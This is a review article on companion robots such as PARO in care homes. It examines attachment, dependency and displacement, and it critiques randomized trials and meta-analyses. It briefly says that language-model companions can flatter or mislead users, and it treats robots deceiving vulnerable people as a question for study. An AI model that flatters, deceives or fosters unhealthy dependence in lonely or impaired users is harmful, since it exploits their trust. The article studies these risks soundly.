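# Dependency on companion robots in elder care and what it implies for AI companions

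## Companion robots in elder care and the fear of dependency

A companion robot is a physical machine, often shaped like an animal or a small person, that provides company through touch, movement, sound or speech. Care homes have used such robots since the early 2000s, mostly with residents who are lonely or have dementia. The best known is PARO, a robotic baby seal that the engineer Takanori Shibata developed at a Japanese state research institute. Supporters present these robots as a remedy for loneliness and distress where staff are scarce. Critics feared early on that old people would come to depend on the robots, and that families and institutions would treat the machines as a reason to stay away. People now have the same worry about chatbots built on large language models, which many use for company and emotional support. Because companion robots have been in use for longer, researchers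 have had time to observe what happens after the novelty fades and after the robot is taken away.

### The machines

PARO is roughly the size of a newborn baby and has white or golden artificial fur. According to Sheffield Robotics' *Paro seal*, it has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and position, and it blinks and moves its head and limbs in response to what happens around it. It plays recordings of harp seal cries but does not speak. It can detect whether someone is stroking or hitting it, learn to respond to a name, and record what it was doing when someone stroked it. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that development took more than ten years and about US$20 million of government support. About 5,000 were in use at that time, 3,000 of them in Japan. Each cost about US$3,800 in Japan and 5,000 euros in Europe.

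Sony's robot dog AIBO looks more like a machine. The early models described in *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) had a metallic body, could walk and chase a ball, and sensed distance, acceleration, sound, vibration and pressure. They displayed six programmed "emotions" through their tail, movements and the colour and shape of their eyes. Sony stopped production in 2006 and brought out a new version in 2018, with cameras and an internet connection, so early AIBO studies concern a cruder device than the one now on sale. Joy for All cats and dogs, which the toy company Hasbro launched in 2015, are much simpler and cost little more than a hundred dollars. They don't walk or learn. The cat purrs, meows and rolls over when someone strokes it, and the dog barks and turns its head at the sound of a voice.

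Lovot, from the Japanese company Groove X, is a soft, rounded robot on wheels. It uses cameras, microphones and touch sensors to recognize faces, follow people around and respond to hugs (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*). Unlike PARO, which stays where someone puts it down, Lovot can approach a resident and initiate contact.

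Two of the most studied robots, Pepper and RoBoHoN, can talk. Pepper, made by the Japanese company SoftBank, is a wheeled humanoid about as tall as a young child. It speaks, gestures, and estimates a person's emotions from their face and tone of voice. SoftBank has stopped making it, but some care homes still use it. A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) watched one lead an exercise class in Japan beside a human handler doing the same movements. Sharp's RoBoHoN is a tabletop humanoid 19.5 centimetres high. In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) placed a seated version in the homes of people who lived alone. It sent the user's speech to a remote server for transcription and answered aloud, turning its head towards the voice. It gave morning greetings, sang, told simple jokes, and offered news or weather when it detected a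 suitable word.

A language-model companion is a chatbot or voice agent that generates its replies with a large language model and that people use for company or emotional support. An early ancestor is ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned a user's typed words back into questions by matching and substituting strings of text. Turkle (2007) recounts in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was surprised that some of his students wanted to be alone with it. A language model composes new sentences that fit the whole conversation so far, on almost any subject, and many products also store facts about the user between conversations. PARO leaves the user to supply all the words and most of the meaning, whereas a language-model companion replies in words of its own, so it can agree, advise, flatter or mislead. It usually has no body to hold. People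 carry it on their phones at all hours and generally use it alone, and the company that runs it can alter or withdraw it overnight. A robot can also run on a language model, in which case both descriptions apply.

### The care home as a setting

Most of the evidence on companion robots comes from settings unlike those in which people use chatbots. In many countries, more than half of care-home residents have dementia, which is often accompanied by anxiety, depression and agitation, such as restlessness, shouting, pacing and hitting out. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2019) notes that about three quarters of patients with dementia in acute hospitals show behavioural or psychiatric symptoms during their stay, and that doctors often respond by prescribing antipsychotic drugs. This gives care homes a clinical reason to try a robot, which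 they hope will calm residents as well as keep them company. Physical frailty further limits residents' alternatives. Hung and colleagues ran a Lovot project in Canada with 36 people whose average age was about 87, and 61% of them used a wheelchair.

Loneliness is common in care homes even though residents are seldom far from other people. Spouses and friends have died, children may live far away, and the staff have little time to sit and talk. In Australia in 2004, staffing made up 75–80% of operating costs in high-care homes, and aged-care nurses earned up to 25% less than nurses in acute care. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, builds much of its case on such figures. It points out that for many frail people the only regular company is whoever washes them, feeds them or cleans the room. Swiss residents and carers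 still complained about staffing when Mihailov and Wangmo interviewed them about the robot Pepper for *Does Humanness Matter?* (2025). One older participant said that carers were overworked and would welcome anyone, or anything, that kept people entertained.

Residents also rarely choose the device. Someone who downloads a chatbot has decided to try it, whereas a resident meets a robot because a manager bought it or a researcher brought it, and staff decide who gets it and for how long. Hung and colleagues describe a Canadian home where staff invited only English speakers to sessions with PARO, although the robot seal needs no language. Refusing the robot can be as hard as getting access to it. PARO's power switch is hidden between its tail fins, and the 2019 review by Hung and colleagues cites residents with dementia who did not know how to turn the robot off.

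### Attachment, dependency and their neighbours

Writers on companion robots use "attachment", "dependence" and "isolation" loosely, and often treat one as proof of another. Yamazaki and colleagues, for instance, at one point explain emotional attachment as the distress a person feels when someone takes the robot away. In elder care, "dependence" usually means needing other people's help with washing, dressing or moving about. A robot could reduce that kind of dependence while creating emotional dependence.

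Attachment is an emotional bond with a robot or chatbot, and it may be harmless or helpful. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, spent years introducing older people in Massachusetts to robots, including My Real Baby, a doll that cries when "hungry" and settles when someone feeds and rocks it. *Alone Together* (Turkle, 2011) describes Andy, a 76-year-old nursing-home resident whose children no longer visited. He kept the doll on his windowsill, named it after his ex-wife and talked to it about their divorce. He said that seeing it in the morning felt like having somebody watch over him. Andy had plainly formed a bond, but we can't tell from that alone whether it harmed him. Turkle believed that he would rather have talked to a person if enough people had visited.

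Dependency is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms them or crowds out other parts of life. Rose, a middle-aged woman who had a talking robot diet coach at home for a six-week study, came near it. Turkle describes how she dodged the researcher's e-mails and calls when it was time to return the robot, kept it two extra weeks, and then asked for one more conversation. Rose found the reliance hard to give up, but she had a husband and other company, and Turkle reports no harm, so her case meets only half of the definition. Many stories that people tell as warnings about dependency also show only that the reliance was hard to give up.

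Removal distress is loneliness, grief or agitation after a companion is gone, switched off or changed. One participant in the study by Yamazaki and colleagues, an 83-year-old woman in a private room at a nursing home, had the robot RoBoHoN for 120 days. She had screamed and yelled daily before it came, and her caregiver said that this grew more frequent after the robot was taken away, especially at night. Such distress can come from dependency, but it can equally come from losing something good, as grief does when a healthy friendship ends.

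Social withdrawal is the user's own retreat from other people. Edna, who was 82 and lived alone, was playing with her two-year-old great-granddaughter when Turkle's team handed her a My Real Baby. For most of the next hour she fed and soothed the doll and ignored the child, who brought her biscuits and asked for lunch. When she gave the doll back, she said she felt no connection to it, so by her own account she withdrew without becoming attached. A single hour with a new object also cannot show a lasting change in how someone treats her family.

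Displacement is a fall in human contact because staff, relatives or institutions let the machine take their place. It can happen without the user doing or feeling anything. Tim, 53, visited his mother several times a week in a nursing home where she had long sat staring at a wall. He told Turkle that he was glad of PARO because "it makes it easier to walk out that door." Turkle does not say whether he left sooner or came less often. His relief shows how displacement could begin, but we would need a record of his visits to know whether it did.

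Separating these concerns matters in practice because they need different remedies. Gradually withdrawing the robot might ease a resident's distress at losing it, but would not stop a manager from cutting the evening shift. A staffing rule would protect residents from having human carers replaced by the robot, without addressing one resident's preference for the robot over her neighbours.

### The critics' fears as predictions

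The early critics argued mainly from what robots lack and from how care budgets work. The roboticist Tony Prescott objected that ethicists had offered slippery-slope arguments without establishing how likely the bad outcomes were, and in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* he asked for equal attention to what might prevent them. His objection is fair, and the way to meet it is to restate the fears as four testable claims: the benefits will prove illusory or brief, users will become over-attached, human contact will fall, and robots will deceive vulnerable users.

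Sparrow and Sparrow wrote that no robot then in existence could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, and suspected that many AIBOs already lay forgotten in cupboards. Sharkey and Sharkey observed that a prisoner in solitary confinement might gain from a robot but would gain far more from friendly company. Showing that a robot is better than an empty afternoon therefore proves little. The suitable test is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the robot. One comparison group should get a plush-toy control, meaning the same robot switched off or a similar soft toy, to isolate the effect of the robot's responses. Another should get the same amount of time with a person. The researchers must also keep the human presence equal across groups. Turkle often had the impression that residents came to robot sessions for the sake of her research assistants, and if only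 the robot group had a friendly assistant, the assistant's effect would be mistaken for the robot's. To find out whether benefits last, researchers have to run the trial for months and keep measuring after the sessions end.

The fear of over-attachment conflicts with the expectation of boredom, since a robot that people tire of in a week will not come to dominate their lives. Both could still be true of different people, so an average can hide the few who become over-attached. The US National Science Foundation, in an account of Turkle's research, described the fear that a robot constantly with an elderly person may come to mean more to that person than other people do. Short trials are a weak test of this. In the Canadian projects of Hung and colleagues, sessions lasted between 5 and 30 minutes, far less exposure than a robot that sits in the bedroom all day. Long observation is a better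 test, with interviews and attachment questionnaires before the robot arrives, while it is there and after it is removed. A comparison group matters too, because a lonely person may grow lonelier over the same months without a robot. Ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods watching daily life, can show how a bond forms and what it replaces, but not how often that happens.

The fear that robots will replace human contact rests on economics. Sparrow and Sparrow accepted that robots might let the same number of staff give better care, but expected that managers under cost pressure would use them to employ fewer people. Sharkey and Sharkey imagined relatives saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to." An ordinary trial can easily miss this substitution because the research brings extra people into the building. Hung and colleagues saw no substitution while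 their team was present, but when they returned to collect the PARO they had left, they found that staff had placed it with residents without supervision. The evidence has to come from ordinary use, through counts of staff hours and family visits, timed observation of who talks to whom, and comparisons between homes that adopt robots and homes that do not. However, homes that buy robots may differ from the rest in wealth or management. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes a study that addressed this problem by combining 2017 survey data from about 860 Japanese nursing homes with differences in robot subsidies between prefectures. A subsidy makes adoption more likely for reasons that have little to do with how any one home is run, so differences that follow the subsidy can more plausibly be attributed to the robots.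 The survey also covered lifting, mobility and monitoring machines, so it is a better test of care robots in general than of companions.

Deception is the hardest of the four to measure. Sparrow and Sparrow held that people can feel cared for by a robot only if they are deluded about what it is, and Turkle asked whether attachments that rest on the fiction of being known and cared about can be good for us. Sharkey and Sharkey were less sure that users are fooled, and suggested that some knowingly play along. Researchers can ask users whether the robot is alive or has feelings, and watch how they treat it. They need both methods because what people say can differ from how they act. Andy, for example, assured Turkle that his doll was a toy but also asked it whether it loved him. When advanced dementia makes interviews impossible, observers must infer belief from gesture and tone, which leaves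 much room for error. Studies of belief cannot decide whether a comforting illusion wrongs the person who has it, because that is a moral question.

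## Randomized trials in care homes and private homes

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports an Australian trial that came close to the randomized test described above. Between June 2014 and May 2015, the researchers enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane. They randomized whole homes because residents who shared a lounge would have encountered each other's robots. Nine homes with 138 residents received PARO, ten homes with 140 residents received a plush toy as a control, and nine homes with 137 residents continued with usual care. The residents were in their mid-eighties on average, and more than half lived in secure dementia units.

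### PARO against the same seal switched off

The plush toy was a PARO with its robotic functions disabled, so it had the same fur and face. In both groups, a research assistant brought the seal to the resident on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for ten weeks, recited a short introduction, and left the resident to use it freely for 15 minutes. Earlier researchers had mostly used sessions in which a trained facilitator stayed to guide the interaction. Moyle and colleagues wanted to know what effect the robot had without that help.

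In the script printed in the trial's protocol, Moyle, Beattie and colleagues (2015), *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation*, the assistant promises to sit nearby and read a book, so residents were not quite alone with the robot or toy. On some days the assistant was also filming. The script also raised different expectations in the two groups. Residents with PARO heard that it would respond to their touch and voice, while residents with the toy heard that it could not move.

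Residents in the PARO group had on average 25.8 of a possible 30 sessions, each 15 minutes long, over ten weeks. They spent about six and a half hours with the robot in total, or 39 minutes a week, which is less than 0.5% of the week.

The researchers measured the effects in two ways. Assistants made half-hour films of each resident before the trial began, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. During the ten weeks of sessions, each film covered the 15 minutes before the seal arrived and the 15 minutes with it. Trained coders timed how long the resident looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. The score for each behaviour was its duration in the second 15 minutes minus its duration in the first. Care staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory at the start and in weeks 10 and 15, rating how often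 the resident had shown each of 14 agitated behaviours over the previous two weeks. Total scores range from 14 to 70.

Residents looked at PARO for longer than at the toy, by 13.06 points (95% confidence interval 9.06 to 17.05), and talked more, by 3.61 points (0.81 to 6.40). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.61 for looking and 0.29 for talking. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. They found no clear difference in behavioural engagement, such as handling the seal, or in how much residents used it to engage with other people.

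The 13-point difference is harder to interpret because the article describes the video scores as measures of time but does not state whether they are seconds or percentages of the session. Percentages seem more likely. In week 1, the PARO group's mean score for behavioural engagement was about 38, with a standard deviation of 39. If the unit were seconds, a few residents who held the seal for the whole 15 minutes would have scored up to 900 each and pushed both figures far higher. If the scores are percentages, residents with PARO spent about two minutes more looking and half a minute more talking per session than those with the toy; if they are seconds, the differences were 13 seconds and less than four seconds. The effect sizes are the same either way. Longer looking is also weak evidence that residents felt better, because an object that moves and cries tends to attract attention.

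PARO had no clear advantage over the toy seal on mood or agitation. It led by 0.79 points on pleasure (−0.15 to 1.74) and by 1.28 points on reducing agitation seen on video (−1.66 to 4.21). These intervals are too wide to show that the two seals were equally good. The interval for pleasure includes advantages larger than PARO's 1.12-point lead over usual care.

Compared with usual care, PARO increased pleasure (d = 0.20) and reduced the agitation seen on film (d = 0.12), while the toy seal did not clearly do either. However, the direct comparison between PARO and the toy does not support the conclusion that the robotics made the difference. Both seals reduced the time residents spent showing no emotion by similar amounts. Usual care is also a weak comparison for the robot itself, because nobody visited those residents to give them something to hold and say a few friendly words.

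The staff ratings do not match the results from the films. After ten weeks, the three groups did not differ on the agitation inventory. The PARO group did 1.89 points better than usual care, with an interval from 5.81 points better to 2.02 points worse. Missing data may be part of the reason. Many staff left the form blank or unfinished, and the article gives average changes for only 209 of the 415 residents. Moyle and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying forward each resident's last rating, which tends to hide change. The two methods also covered different periods. The films were used to compare 15 minutes with the seal to the 15 minutes before, whereas staff rated two whole weeks, in which the resident had spent about an hour and a half with the seal. The simplest explanation is that residents were slightly calmer while they had the robot and much the same for the rest of the day.

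Part of the early benefit was novelty. The table gives the average change in pleasure within the filmed half-hour.

| Time of filming | PARO | Plush toy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.10 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Week 1 | 6.15 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| Week 5 | 4.59 | 2.97 | 0.46 |
| Week 10 | 2.71 | 1.52 | 0.53 |
| Week 15, after sessions ended | 0.07 | −0.62 | 0.63 |

In week 1, PARO clearly gave residents more pleasure than the toy did (d = 0.59). By week 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by week 10 pleasure from PARO had fallen by more than half. Looking at PARO declined less than pleasure did, and PARO's lead over the toy on this measure was almost as large in week 10 as in week 1. Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction that robots would soon bore people was partly right about enjoyment, but these residents had not lost interest after two and a half months.

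The PARO group also showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5, and more than the toy group in week 5. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the films and found that a small number of residents accounted for the anger. These residents were angry because PARO had interrupted what one of them was doing, other residents kept handling it, or the assistant had taken it away. None was angry at the seal itself. Moyle and colleagues list the anger as a possible adverse effect. The anger when PARO was taken away is the only sign in the trial of distress at losing the robot, and they don't say how many residents showed it.

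The protocol included measurements at week 15 to test whether benefits would last after the robot was withdrawn, but these can also show whether residents were worse off without it. On average they were not. The PARO group did not differ from the usual-care group in pleasure, sadness, anger, anxiety or filmed agitation. The only significant difference in mood was that the toy group showed less pleasure than the usual-care group. This could easily be chance, because the article contains more than a hundred secondary comparisons and about five would cross the usual significance threshold by luck alone.

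The absence of a rebound is only mildly reassuring. A film score is the difference between two halves of the same half-hour, and in week 15 PARO was absent from both, so a resident who was miserable throughout would have scored zero. The staff ratings are more useful here because they compare week 15 with the start of the trial. They favoured PARO over usual care by 3.95 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.064). A pooled review, *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, treats a 15-week agitation result from 139 people as significant. The number of people and the size of the effect both match the raw staff ratings from this trial, before Moyle and colleagues adjusted for the fact that residents of the same home tend to resemble each other. Neither the raw nor the adjusted ratings suggest that agitation rose after PARO was removed, although an agitation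 scale would not show whether residents quietly missed PARO.

The same residents wore armbands that recorded movement and sleep for 24 hours at a time. *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* (2018) reports that by week 10 the PARO group's daytime step count had fallen more than that of the usual-care group, and its night-time step count had fallen more than that of the toy group. Some differences remained in week 15, when the PARO group's night-time steps were down compared with both other groups. Sleep did not change. Fewer steps at night could mean less restless pacing, which would be welcome, but fewer steps by day could mean that frail people were getting less exercise, and the armbands cannot distinguish pacing from exercise. It is also odd that an effect of 39 minutes a week with a robot would last five weeks after the robot was gone when the effect on mood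 did not, so a chance difference between the homes is a serious possibility.

Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an alternative when money is limited, and that PARO should be used when staff are busy elsewhere, not to replace them. *The cost effectiveness of using PARO* (2018) also supports the toy as the cheaper option, putting the extra cost per resident during the trial at $37.26 for the toy and $50.47 for PARO. The cost per point of agitation avoided was almost the same, at $12.85 for the toy and $13.01 for PARO, but these figures are based on improvements that were not statistically significant. The toy in the trial was also a PARO with its robotic features disabled, which is unusually expensive and realistic for a soft toy, so the trial does not show how well a cheap one would have worked.

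Residents with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from PARO, according to a later analysis of the PARO group reported in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*. The researchers who did the analysis advised against using PARO with severely agitated residents. This is a problem for care homes because staff most want an alternative to drugs for the most agitated residents.

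### Living dogs, humanoid robots and ordinary activities

The trials that gave companion robots their reputation for reducing loneliness are older and had weaker comparison groups. In 2008 Banks, Willoughby and Banks compared Sony's AIBO with a living dog in long-term care, and in 2013 Robinson and colleagues tested PARO in rest homes and hospitals. Both teams reported that loneliness fell (Murayama and Takase, 2025, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*). In Robinson's trial the robot group ended 7 points better than the comparison group on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, a substantial difference given that scores typically vary by about 10 points. But the comparison group received standard care, so a visitor with a soft toy might have helped as much. In 2022 Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the talking robot Pepper in care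 homes and found no significant change in loneliness.

Banks's trial is unusual because it measured attachment. Residents became attached to AIBO as well as to the living dog, but loneliness did not fall more among those who were more attached. If that holds more widely, a robot can relieve loneliness in people who have not bonded strongly with it, and strong attachment is not evidence that the robot is helping. The trial did not establish whether anyone's attachment had become dependency.

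In Norway, Jøranson and colleagues (2015) ran group sessions with PARO, led by trained nurses, twice a week for 12 weeks. They reported less agitation and depression, and followed residents up after the sessions ended. The 2019 review by Hung and colleagues reports that quality of life stayed stable in the PARO group while it worsened in the comparison group. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that the benefit was among people with severe dementia, who also used fewer psychotropic drugs. The pooled review mentioned above lists an agitation result at 24 weeks for 51 people, apparently from this trial. It favours PARO by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.88 in favour to 0.23 against, so the lasting effect on agitation is uncertain. The trial also cannot separate the effect of PARO from that of the nurse and the rest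 of the group. Moyle's trial used PARO without the nurse or the group and found much less benefit, which suggests that they may account for a good part of the effect in Norway, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to establish this.

*Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* describes a trial in which a Spanish team led by Valentí Soler compared PARO with a humanoid robot and a living dog. The first phase divided 101 nursing-home residents with dementia between NAO, the small humanoid (30 people), PARO (33) and standard care (38). The second phase divided 110 residents between PARO (42), the dog (36) and standard care (32). Sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, twice a week for three months, for a total of 12 to 16 hours. According to Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017), *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People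 With Dementia*, PARO had no clear advantage over the humanoid or the dog. Both robots seemed to reduce apathy, but PARO also seemed to increase irritability and other psychiatric symptoms. The last measurement came when the sessions ended, so nobody knows whether either effect lasted.

Moyle's 2013 pilot, with fewer than twenty residents, compared group sessions with PARO, a robot seal, to a reading group. Quality of life improved with PARO, but residents also wandered more. When Thodberg and colleagues (2016) had a person visit residents with a dog, PARO or a toy cat, depressive symptoms fell in the comparison group as well as the PARO group. This fits the suspicion that some of the benefit people credit to robots comes from having a visitor.

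In a small trial with longer sessions, researchers' observations again differed from staff ratings, as Moyle had found with film. *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia* (Pu, Moyle and colleagues, 2020) randomized 43 residents with dementia and chronic pain to usual care or to half an hour alone with PARO on five days a week for six weeks. Researchers who watched residents before and after each session saw fewer signs of pain in the PARO group, and those residents needed fewer as-required drugs. Staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression showed no difference. The drug records are useful because they don't depend on an observer who has just seen the resident cuddling a robot. But this was a pilot without a toy group, and the reduction in drugs needs to be replicated.

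### Robots in private homes

At home nobody schedules the sessions, so people can use a robot much more. Liang and colleagues recruited 30 pairs in Auckland, each a person with dementia and the relative or friend who cared for them. For six weeks, half of the pairs had their own PARO at home, and the person with dementia also joined short group sessions at a day centre. Eight people spent at least ten minutes a day with the robot at home, and seven of them spent more than half an hour. At that rate someone would pass Moyle's ten-week total in 13 days. Two people did not want to use PARO in either place, and another kept switching it off.

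At the day centre, the PARO group smiled more than the comparison group. At home, the groups did not differ in agitation, other psychiatric symptoms or stress hormones. The trial was far too small to settle those questions, since the researchers had sized it to detect only a very large effect.

Carers rated depressive symptoms on a standard scale, where a score above 10 suggests a probable depressive episode. In the PARO group, the average fell from 6.38 to 4.77 while the robot was there, then rose to 7.77 six weeks after the researchers took it back. The comparison group's average fell from 8.27 to 4.91 and then stayed about the same, at 5.18. Liang and colleagues suggest that PARO had lifted people's mood and that removing it undid the benefit.

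The first half of that explanation is doubtful, because the comparison group improved at least as much without a robot. The later rise is harder to dismiss, and it is the only result in these trials that looks like harm from removing the robot. However, it comes from only 13 people with PARO and 11 without, and both averages stayed below the threshold for probable depression. Losing PARO may also have affected the carers who gave the ratings. One carer used to hand over PARO in the morning so that she could get ready for work without leaving her relative distressed. Carers who had lost that help may have had harder days and seen more sadness in the person they were looking after.

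Murayama and Takase randomized 73 people who lived alone in and around Tokyo, had no recorded cognitive impairment, and had scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. Of these, 68 finished the trial. The average age was 82, and 94% were women. For four weeks, half of them had BOCCO emo, a small talking robot that gave reminders, greetings and quizzes. Loneliness on the 20-to-80 scale fell from 41.2 to 37.4 in the robot group and from 39.3 to 38.9 in the comparison group. The researchers estimated that the robot reduced loneliness by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Wellbeing also improved slightly, while depression and the frequency of contact with other people did not change measurably.

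The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, the gap that Robinson's team had reported, but the benefit was less than half that. They suggest that older Japanese people may be less willing to report negative feelings, and that people at home lead more varied lives than care-home residents.

But trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's side of the conversation. When a participant spoke to the robot, an operator received the message and wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could also send messages through the robot. The comparison group received nothing. The trial therefore tested a human messaging service delivered through a robot, and participants may have felt less lonely because of the people writing the messages. Murayama and Takase think the result probably extends to automated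 robots, because participants' comments resembled those in studies of such robots. However, some participants said that replies written by people made the exchanges feel authentic, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

In a trial published in December 2025, Steven Albert and colleagues gave simpler robots to people at home. Psychiatric News' *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) reports that they enrolled 50 older people, 24 of them with dementia, each with a carer. Half could choose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy straight away, and the rest received one at the end. After four weeks, carers' ratings of positive emotion had risen from 40.7 to 45.9 in the robot group and fallen from 43.7 to 41.6 in the other group. Negative emotion fell slightly in both.

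The robot group started 3 points lower, so some of its gain may be drift back towards the average. All the ratings came from carers who knew which people had a robot pet, and the researchers did not interview the older people. Albert's team proposed comparing the robots with a plain stuffed animal next, as Moyle had done in care homes ten years earlier.

### Blinding, dose and unmeasured outcomes

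A drug trial can use a placebo to control for expectation, but people can tell whether the robot seal in their lap is moving, and so can their carers. This problem is worst when outcomes are subjective, as with loneliness questionnaires and carers' ratings of mood. Moyle's team went further than most to limit it. Families consented without knowing which group their relative's home would join, and each video coder worked on only one group, so that coders would not know what the other groups received. But if the coders of the PARO videos had been slightly quicker to recognize pleasure, the difference would have looked like an effect of the robot. The coders agreed closely in reliability checks, which makes a large error of this kind unlikely, but many of the effects were small enough that a small error could matter.

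Nearly all the trials offered only modest contact with the robots. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019) reviewed care-home studies in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* and found that sessions mostly lasted 10 to 40 minutes, two or three times a week, for four weeks to four months. One crossover trial of a robotic cat consisted of a single ten-minute session. The following table shows how much contact the trials offered.

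| Trial | People randomized | Comparison | Contact offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyle and colleagues, PARO | 415 | Switched-off PARO; usual care | Up to 7.5 hours over 10 weeks |
| Valentí Soler and colleagues, PARO and NAO | 101, then 110 | Living dog (second phase); standard care | 12 to 16 hours over 3 months |
| Pu and colleagues, PARO | 43 | Usual care | Up to 15 hours over 6 weeks |
| Liang and colleagues, PARO | 30 pairs | Standard care | Free use at home for 6 weeks |
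| Murayama and Takase, BOCCO emo | 73 | No robot | Free use at home for 4 weeks |
| Albert and colleagues, robot pets | 50 pairs | Robot after the trial | Kept at home for 4 weeks |

Scheduled sessions limit what researchers can learn about dependency from a trial, however many people take part. Somebody else decides when the robot is available, so a resident who wants it all day cannot have it. The home trials did not have that restriction, but they were small and lasted no more than six weeks. Murayama and Takase's participants exchanged messages with the robot 5.5 times a day on average, and the heaviest user 18 times. A four-week average does not show whether that person's use was increasing or whether it displaced anything else.

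Moyle, Pu, Liang, Valentí Soler, Murayama and their colleagues did not set out to measure dependency. They chose outcomes such as agitation, mood, apathy, pain and loneliness, which is natural when testing a treatment. To detect dependency, they would have needed to record whether residents asked for the robot between sessions, turned down meals or visitors to stay with it, or resisted giving it back. They would also have needed large groups. If 34 people use a robot and none becomes dependent, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. If none of 138 people does, the number in Moyle's PARO group, the rate could still be as high as about 2%.

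Abbott and colleagues looked for adverse events as an outcome in their review, and Moyle's protocol required the team to record all of them and report them to the ethics committee, the homes and the families. Moyle's main article gives deaths, moves and withdrawals for each group and discusses the anger seen on film, but it contains no tally of adverse events. After the sessions began, nobody left the PARO group except through death or relocation, which suggests that few residents found the robot intolerable. Among their general observations, Liang and colleagues mention a person who pushed PARO away because its noises were irritating.

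Murayama and Takase gave out their final questionnaire when staff came to collect the robot. Moyle's follow-up came five weeks after the last session, and Liang's came six weeks after the robots left. These trials therefore also lack measurements from the first days without the robot, when distress over its removal would be easiest to see.

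## Why pooled analyses of the trials disagree

Most of these trials are too small to settle much on their own, so reviewers combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise ones. Because researchers use different questionnaires, reviewers first express each result in standard deviations, as Cohen's d does.

Two recent meta-analyses leave opposite impressions. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies of 1,083 older people and found that robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.92), or roughly 6 points on the UCLA scale. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, gathered 34 randomized trials with 2,476 participants and found a statistically significant benefit on only one of seven outcomes. They concluded that the evidence does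 not yet support routine use.

### Outcomes, participants and comparison groups

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Kim and Jeon did not analyse loneliness. They analysed agitation, depression, quality of life, cognitive function, stress and pain, social-communicative skills, and neuropsychiatric symptoms (the disturbances of mood, perception and behaviour that often accompany dementia). A robot could, for example, make a resident less lonely without improving her cognitive function.

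Kim and Jeon's 34 trials also included nine trials of children with autism and four of children in hospital. All five trials behind the average for social skills involved autistic children, and four of the six behind the average for stress and pain involved children, so these averages have little bearing on a care home. However, everyone in the trials of neuropsychiatric symptoms and agitation had dementia, so including children cannot explain why those results were weak.

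Mehrabi and Ghezelbash included 11 studies without a control group, in which researchers measured the same people before and after they had a robot. In such studies, scores drifting back towards the average or the effect of a researcher's visits can look like an effect of the robot.

Oddly, the uncontrolled studies lowered the overall average. Loneliness fell by 0.40 standard deviations in those studies, compared with 0.88 in the eight controlled ones. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that stronger designs detect the effect better. Extreme results are a more likely explanation, since the variance between studies was 1.01 in the controlled group and only 0.04 in the uncontrolled group. Four of the 20 controlled estimates came from one Turkish trial of a robotic cat for hospital patients on dialysis. The effect in that trial was almost 1.9 standard deviations larger than in private homes.

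The confidence interval printed for the controlled studies also appears to be wrong. It runs from −1.71 to 0.042, where a minus sign means less loneliness, and so includes zero. But the p-value beside it is .042, which is below .05, so the interval should exclude zero. The interval should also be symmetrical around the average of −0.878, and its lower limit is 0.83 below that, so its upper limit should be about −0.05. A dropped minus sign would explain the discrepancy, because −0.042 fits, allowing for rounding. The result was therefore just significant, but the true average could be anywhere from almost no benefit to an implausibly large one.

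Missing studies may also have inflated the average. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash ran Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The result suggested that some such studies were missing. They argued that a shortage of bad results is natural because robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier. But the published average would be too high even if the missing studies had simply found no effect.

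The reviewers judged quality by different standards too. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash removed the questions about blinding and concealed allocation from their checklist because they considered these impractical in robot studies. In their table, 13 of the 19 studies then earned at least 70% of the available points. Kim and Jeon counted the lack of blinding against the trials and rated none of the 34 as having a low risk of bias. Using GRADE, a standard system for rating confidence in evidence, they rated certainty as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for the other six outcomes.

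### The correction for small numbers of trials

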